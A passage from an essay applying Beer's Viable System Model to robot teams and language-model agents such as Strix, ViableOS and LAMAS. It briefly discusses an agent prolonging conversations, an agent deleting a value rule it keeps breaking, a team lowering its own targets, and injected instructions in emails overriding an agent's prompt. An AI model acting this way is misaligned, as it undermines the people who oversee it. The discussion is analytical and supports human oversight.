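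Bidding might have done well on this conveyor, because information in the ViaBots simulation was accurate. *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation* tested bidding against a threshold method, in which a robot takes a task once the task's urgency passes a set level. Bidding was more efficient when information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, the threshold method allocated tasks equally well using a fraction of the resources. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) compares several families of methods when communication between robots is poor. None of the ViaBots experiments varied the reliability of messages.

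### How decentralised is the management?

Ardavs and colleagues describe management in Beer's model as structurally decentralised, because any component can perform management functions. Yet when they paused the only agent in the System 3 role, the units stopped exchanging robots and performance fell by 40 per cent.

Only one agent held this role at the time, though many may be able to hold it. In robotics, centralised allocation usually means that one node makes the decisions, as *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* explains, while decentralised allocation spreads them across the robots. ViaBots is a hybrid in which System 3 decides how much capacity each line of work needs and the System 2 units decide which robots move.

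Beer would have expected trouble without System 3, so the loss does not count against his model. It is a bigger problem for ViaBots, whose designers call the transfer of roles between agents a key element of long-term adaptivity. In this test no other agent took over System 3, though the robots carried on with their last allocation. A trial with a handover would have shown whether the design can recover from losing its central manager.

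A simpler remedy may be to let each System 2 unit estimate its own shortage while System 3 is sending no messages, since the unit already has data on how many parts are waiting and how fast its robots work. This would be closer to Beer's principle that the units should deal with most of their variety themselves.

*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) presents a similar hybrid. A central planner groups tasks into clusters and assigns each robot to a cluster, within which the robot chooses its own tasks. The stated reasons are that central planning is efficient and local choice is flexible and fault-tolerant. Engineers can evidently arrive at this compromise from ordinary performance concerns.

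### The 2020 assembly line

In *A Design of the ViaBots Model for Industrial Assembly Line Application*, Pudane, Ardavs and colleagues moved the design to physical robots. The robots put cones into holes in boxes, in a pattern that depends on the type of box. The team consists of Baxter, a two-armed packaging robot; an ABB industrial arm; several custom-made arms; and Pepper, a humanoid robot that works only when no other robot can do the task. The cones come in two sizes, and some robots can handle only one of them.

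When a box arrives, the relevant System 2 unit queries its robots on whether they can do the task and how long they would need, then picks one. This is very close to contract-net bidding, with System 2 as the manager. System 3 intervenes only when a unit is stuck because cones of one size have run out or the robot that has them is working for another unit. It can then request supplies from the human user or make the units share robots.

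The units decide more for themselves in this arrangement than in the simulation, where they needed up-to-date control values from System 3 to trade robots sensibly. One agent still runs Systems 3 and 4 alongside its own assembly work, but the others depend on it only when something goes wrong.

Systems 4 and 5 remained limited because the sequence of boxes was fixed, which left System 4 little to predict, and the user again played System 5. Pudane and colleagues say the line is about to be tested and report no results. They planned to add surprises, such as a box with nine holes, and to compare the line with a fixed configuration. Even if the line did clearly better, that comparison would not show whether ordinary bidding could do as well.

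## What does the model offer teams of language-model agents?

The ViaBots designers had to write a formula or rule for each management decision. A large language model, a program trained to continue text, can follow instructions in ordinary English, so a designer can now create a manager by writing a paragraph. Other software turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop, carrying out the actions specified in its output, such as searching files or sending messages, and feeding back the results.

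### What the common frameworks leave open

Defining agents that do the work has become easy. In CrewAI, a common framework, a developer names roles such as researcher, writer and coder, gives each one tools and lists the tasks in order. AutoGen arranges agents into conversations, and LangGraph into a chart of steps. *Governance by Design* (2026) points out that people define the roles, workflows and objectives in all three.

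Suppose the online shop has one agent that sets prices and another that answers customers. A framework will run both, but unless the developer adds a rule, the pricing agent may end a discount that the other agent has just promised a customer. Neither agent will detect that a competitor has closed, or have instructions on whether to put profit before customer loyalty.

Philipp Enderle described this gap in March 2026 in *Your Multi-Agent Framework Handles Operations. What About the Other Five?* Enderle, a former strategy consultant, rated four frameworks against Beer's functions. He found no audit, outside intelligence or identity in any of them, and at best partial coordination or resource control. He gave his own product, ViableOS, full marks. The comparison is lopsided because ViableOS mainly writes instructions for agents, which a developer could also give to agents in the other frameworks,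 and it can even export its designs to LangGraph.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that developers assemble agents by trial and error. They also turn to cybernetics, but build on Ashby and Norbert Wiener instead of Beer's five functions. They use the strong version of Ashby's law, which Heylighen and Joslyn reject.

### Strix and Lumen

Tim Kellogg's *Viable Systems* (January 2026) describes two agents he built. Strix is a personal agent that also runs experiments on other language models at night, and Lumen writes software at his workplace. Kellogg built Strix before he learned of Beer's model, so the model explains that design only in retrospect.

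In both Strix and Lumen, System 1 is tool calling, in which the language model outputs a request to read a file or run a program and the surrounding software carries it out. For System 2, both agents store their memories in Git, a system programmers use to record and merge changes to files, so two copies of Lumen on different computers can combine what they have learned. Strix also has a lock that makes new messages wait until the agent has finished with the current one. Lumen has a queue where it can put a second project it comes across while working on the first.

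In Strix, the scarce resource for System 3 was money. Kellogg first paid for each use of the language model, then switched to a subscription that caps use in five-hour and weekly blocks. The agents set their own priorities within that cap, using a list of the day's top three and a folder of project descriptions. Strix wakes every two hours to work unattended.

System 4 covers anything that brings in outside information, though Kellogg says its real purpose is adaptability. For example, an agent that manages a customer database might regularly check whether a customer is becoming less friendly. The feedback Strix generated on Kellogg's account was that it gave too little weight to System 4, especially to how an agent responds to conditions it has never met. That criticism is fair, since Kellogg names no particular System 4 process in either agent.

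System 5 is a written persona and set of values that the software includes in the language model's input. Kellogg drafts this text, gives the agent real work and feedback, and lets it revise the text. He reports that Lumen was very active without stated values but became autonomous only once it had them.

He found algedonic signals difficult to build in Strix and had not tried them in Lumen. Strix records "wins", such as a successful experiment or responses to its posts, and the last seven days of wins go into its memory. A second agent checks each message Strix has sent for bad habits, such as asking idle questions to prolong a conversation, and sends Strix a note if it finds one.

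The difficulty probably has two causes. First, a signal can affect a language model only as text, and it competes with all the other text in the input. Second, the log of wins is a self-report, because Strix decides what counts as a win. An alarm for failed card payments is easier because it only needs a number to cross a threshold. A weekly log can encourage an agent but cannot interrupt it. According to Strix Research's *VSM*, a set of notes generated by Strix, pain signals should travel faster than pleasure signals because they call for immediate correction.

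### ViableOS

Kellogg put all the functions into a single agent, whereas ViableOS gives them to separate ones. Its template for a software start-up has three working units, for product development, operations and sales. It adds a coordinator, an optimiser, an auditor, a scout and a guardian, so five of the eight agents manage the other three. Each agent gets text files that describe its identity, skills and schedule. Working agents may write only to the coordinator, and the auditor can read their work but not change it.

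Enderle justifies these restrictions by counting channels. If five agents can all write to one another, there are 5 × 4 = 20 one-way channels, and a resource conflict looks the same as an emergency. Sending everything through a coordinator reduces this to ten channels, but the coordinator must handle all the traffic. Beer's school timetable avoided that bottleneck because pupils could read it without asking anyone. The file of shared rules that ViableOS also generates is closer to what Beer had in mind than a coordinator is.

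The auditor restores System 3*, which Thompson had merged into System 3. It runs on a model from a different provider, so it is less likely to repeat the mistakes it is supposed to find, although models from different companies can still share errors if they were trained on similar text.

The other feature is a protocol for orders. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so newer messages push an order out after perhaps 20 to 40 turns, by Enderle's estimate. The agent must therefore acknowledge an order within 30 minutes, carry it out within 48 hours and report with evidence. If it misses a deadline, the matter goes to a higher level. An emergency is meant to reach a person within 15 minutes.

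In March 2026 nothing enforced these deadlines. ViableOS generated the files, but the software to run and monitor the agents was still only planned. ViableOS's 245 automated tests check the file generator, so they cannot show whether the agents would work better. Enderle planned a first trial at his own small healthcare software company.

### The same labels for different parts

Werner (2025) released a third design, a framework for the Ruby programming language. The program airb is built on this framework. It reads and edits files, and it refers to the five functions by name instead of number.

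| Function | Strix and Lumen | ViableOS | airb |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Language model and its tool calls | An agent for each line of work | Tools |
| System 2 | Git, a lock or a queue | Coordinator agent | Rules about whose turn it is |
| System 3 | Spending cap and priority lists | Optimiser agent, with a separate auditor for System 3* | Restricted workspace, confirmations and budgets |
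| System 4 | Tools that bring in outside information | Scout agent | Language model |
| System 5 | Written persona and values | Guardian agent that prepares decisions for people | Name and fixed rules |

The language model belongs to System 1 in Kellogg's agents and to System 4 in airb, while in ViableOS every function has a language model. Kellogg warns that System 4 is "intelligence" in the military sense, meaning information about the outside world, not cleverness. The airb version seems to rest on a different meaning of the word. A language model that chooses which file to edit next is managing present work.

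Designers may reasonably divide the functions differently, so saying that an agent "has a System 4" conveys very little until someone describes the part that performs that function. An AI agent can also misapply the labels, as people do. In *OrgLens*, Belshaw (2026) asked one to analyse organisations using the model. It did better than he expected, but it sometimes swapped the systems or chose the wrong level of recursion.

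### Diagnosis, evaluation and mathematics

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, use Beer's model as a diagnostic checklist. They ask where a system's coordination, regulation, outlook and purpose are located, and what could interrupt the system in an emergency. They mainly argue that a language model can be a very strong System 1 without belonging to a viable whole. Fluent text and code are not evidence that anything coordinates the work, prepares for change or keeps to a stable purpose. This argument usefully corrects the habit of judging a whole system by its language model's test scores.

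Their diagnoses of particular faults are less convincing. They attribute sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, to a weak System 5. But training that rewards answers people like could also cause it, and the remedy would then be different training. Strix had written values and still needed a detector for its habit of prolonging conversations. They also attribute false statements to poor communication between Systems 3 and 4, but don't explain how to check this.

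In *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, Kant (2025) draws a more testable idea from the model. Factorio is a game in which players build automated factories. System 3 favours efficiency and System 4 favours flexibility, and the two conflict because a line built for one product makes it quickly but is hard to convert. System 5 arbitrates between them. Kant argues that fixed tests, such as repairing faults in existing code, cannot measure how well an agent handles this tension, so he proposes changing the objective or disrupting the factory partway through. An evaluator could then record the output before the change and the time the agent takes to recover. Kant uses Beer's functions to design the test and does not say that an agent needs five matching parts to pass it.

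Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, offers a way to write the functions mathematically. An agent has a model that predicts what it will observe. If an observation *o* is unexpected, the agent can revise its beliefs or act to bring the world closer to its prediction. Both reduce a quantity called free energy, which is never lower than −log *p*(*o*), a measure of how improbable the observation was under the model. Goals are represented as predictions. If the shop's order service has a model that predicts responses within one second, a two-second delay is unexpected. The service can then revise its estimate of the traffic or start more copies of itself.

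In these terms, each operating unit reduces its own free energy, and System 2 adds a penalty when neighbouring units disagree about something they share. System 3 works from summaries and steers the units by changing what they expect. System 4 chooses the model that best explains how the environment has behaved, and System 5 sets the expectations that serve as goals. Free energy applies at every level, which fits Beer's principle of recursion, but someone still has to decide what counts as a unit.

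A simple penalty for disagreement does not prevent the swings that System 2 exists to damp. Suppose two purchasing agents see that a shop is 100 items short, and each orders 105 to be safe. The shop now has 110 too many. Each agent then cancels 105 per cent of the surplus, which leaves the shop 121 short. The swings grow, but the penalty stays at zero because the agents agree about the stock at every step.

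### LAMAS, a rival without Beer

In *LAMAS* (2026), Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues proposed an architecture based on older research into organisations of software agents. It separates positions from the members who fill them. A position is like a job description, with rights, obligations and protocols, and a supervising program enforces its rules. A member can be a language-model agent, an ordinary program or a person.

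The supervising programs collect observations, and trigger rules determine whether anything needs doing. If so, the system forms a team, whose members negotiate how to proceed and then act. Ordinary protocols change the outside world, for example by refunding a customer, while second-order protocols change the organisation as it runs. A second-order protocol might raise the amount that the refund position can approve, or rewrite a trigger rule. Before such a change, a simulator estimates its effects using statistical models of the agents, which include how readily they follow their positions' rules. Software also uses event logs to reconstruct how the agents actually work together, and compares the result with the design.

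Beer's model specifies jobs that LAMAS leaves the designer to define. LAMAS could run an organisation with no position for watching competitors, no independent auditor and no way to send emergency alerts straight to the top. But LAMAS specifies much that Beer left vague, including who may do what, how a negotiation proceeds and how the organisation can change its own structure. A list of rights also sets a definite limit on the parts' autonomy, though the designer still has to decide where that limit lies.

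A designer could combine Beer's model with LAMAS by writing his functions as LAMAS positions. This would also expose a risk in LAMAS, whose second-order protocols can change the organisation's performance indicators. A team that keeps missing its targets might therefore lower them. Beer would leave the decision to change the indicators to System 5. Dellen and colleagues report no experiment, so LAMAS has no better evidence of performance than the designs based on Beer's model.

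### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a team organised according to Beer's model with another team that has the same language models and budget. The accounts of Strix, Lumen and ViableOS come from their builders and include no performance measurements. The same is true of Viable System Generator, another single agent based on the five functions. Kellogg says his agents can work for days on hard problems, but agents with the same tools and memory might do so without Beer's model.

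Such a comparison is feasible. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets, varying only the coordination structure and the capability of the language model. The finding in its title is awkward for ViableOS, whose five managing agents would use up part of a fixed budget. Dellen and colleagues likewise say that teams without a carefully designed structure usually do no better than single agents on leading benchmarks. A fair trial would therefore need a strong single agent as well as a rival team for comparison.

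Coordination can still make a large difference. MIT Media Lab's *Intelligence is in the interaction* describes a fishing game in which agents shared a stock of fish that they could exhaust. Changing only the method of coordination raised the total catch from 3,454 to 4,480 and profit from $25,324 to $44,100, because the stock survived. This supports the general idea behind System 2, although the coordination method did not come from Beer.

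The choice of task would also matter. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) compared team structures on four tests of commonsense and social reasoning. Such tests would put a team built on Beer's model at a disadvantage, because a fixed set of questions gives System 4 nothing to watch for. Kant's disrupted factory would be a fairer test, especially if researchers also disabled one function at a time, as the ViaBots group did.

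### Can a written prompt serve as System 5?

Kellogg considers System 5 the most important function and thinks written values can largely supply it. Nobody can direct each step of an agent that works overnight, so its owner has to influence it through the principles it applies. This reasoning applies Beer's argument for autonomy to agents. Strix Research later reduced the minimum specification to values, boundaries and relationships, and made a core identity optional.

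Others leave final decisions to people. The guardian in ViableOS enforces values and monitors the balance between Systems 3 and 4, but it only "prepares human decisions" on policy. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) assigns language models a System 3 task, the preliminary scoring of research, and keeps human judgement in Systems 2 and 5. Fletcher and Khan give a reason for such limits, warning that strongly autonomous AI creates problems of accountability and trust. If a prompt replaces a director, regulators lose a person they could question about a harmful policy.

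Keeping a policy in a prompt is also unreliable. The language model receives its values as text, alongside emails and web pages in which attackers can hide instructions, so something that System 4 reads can override System 5. Wang and colleagues explain that even without an attacker, the original goal can lose influence as other text accumulates. They recommend reinserting the goal at intervals, much as Strix's software does with its values.

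Kellogg believes that training gives a language model several stable patterns of behaviour, and that a written identity only selects which one an agent settles into. If he is right, the company that trained the model has already made part of the choice of identity that belongs to System 5, and an agent will not follow a prompt that conflicts with all of those patterns for long.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate applying a policy from changing it. If the shop's policy is to honour every promised delivery date, a language model can probably settle a conflict between a cheaper supplier and a faster one. Changing the policy is riskier, because Strix can edit the text that defines its values, and an agent that keeps breaking a rule could delete the rule. Wang and colleagues propose a fast loop that holds the goal steady and a slow one that revises it, if necessary by asking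 a person. Kellogg's agents already keep their memories in Git, so an owner could require a person to approve each change to the values, as programmers do with code.

The owner would still have to decide how many conflicts to refer to a person. Someone who rules on every conflict will soon be running daily operations, which is the collapse of System 5 into System 3 that Beer described. If almost no conflicts reach a person, the agent's interpretations may become the actual policy without any change to the written one.
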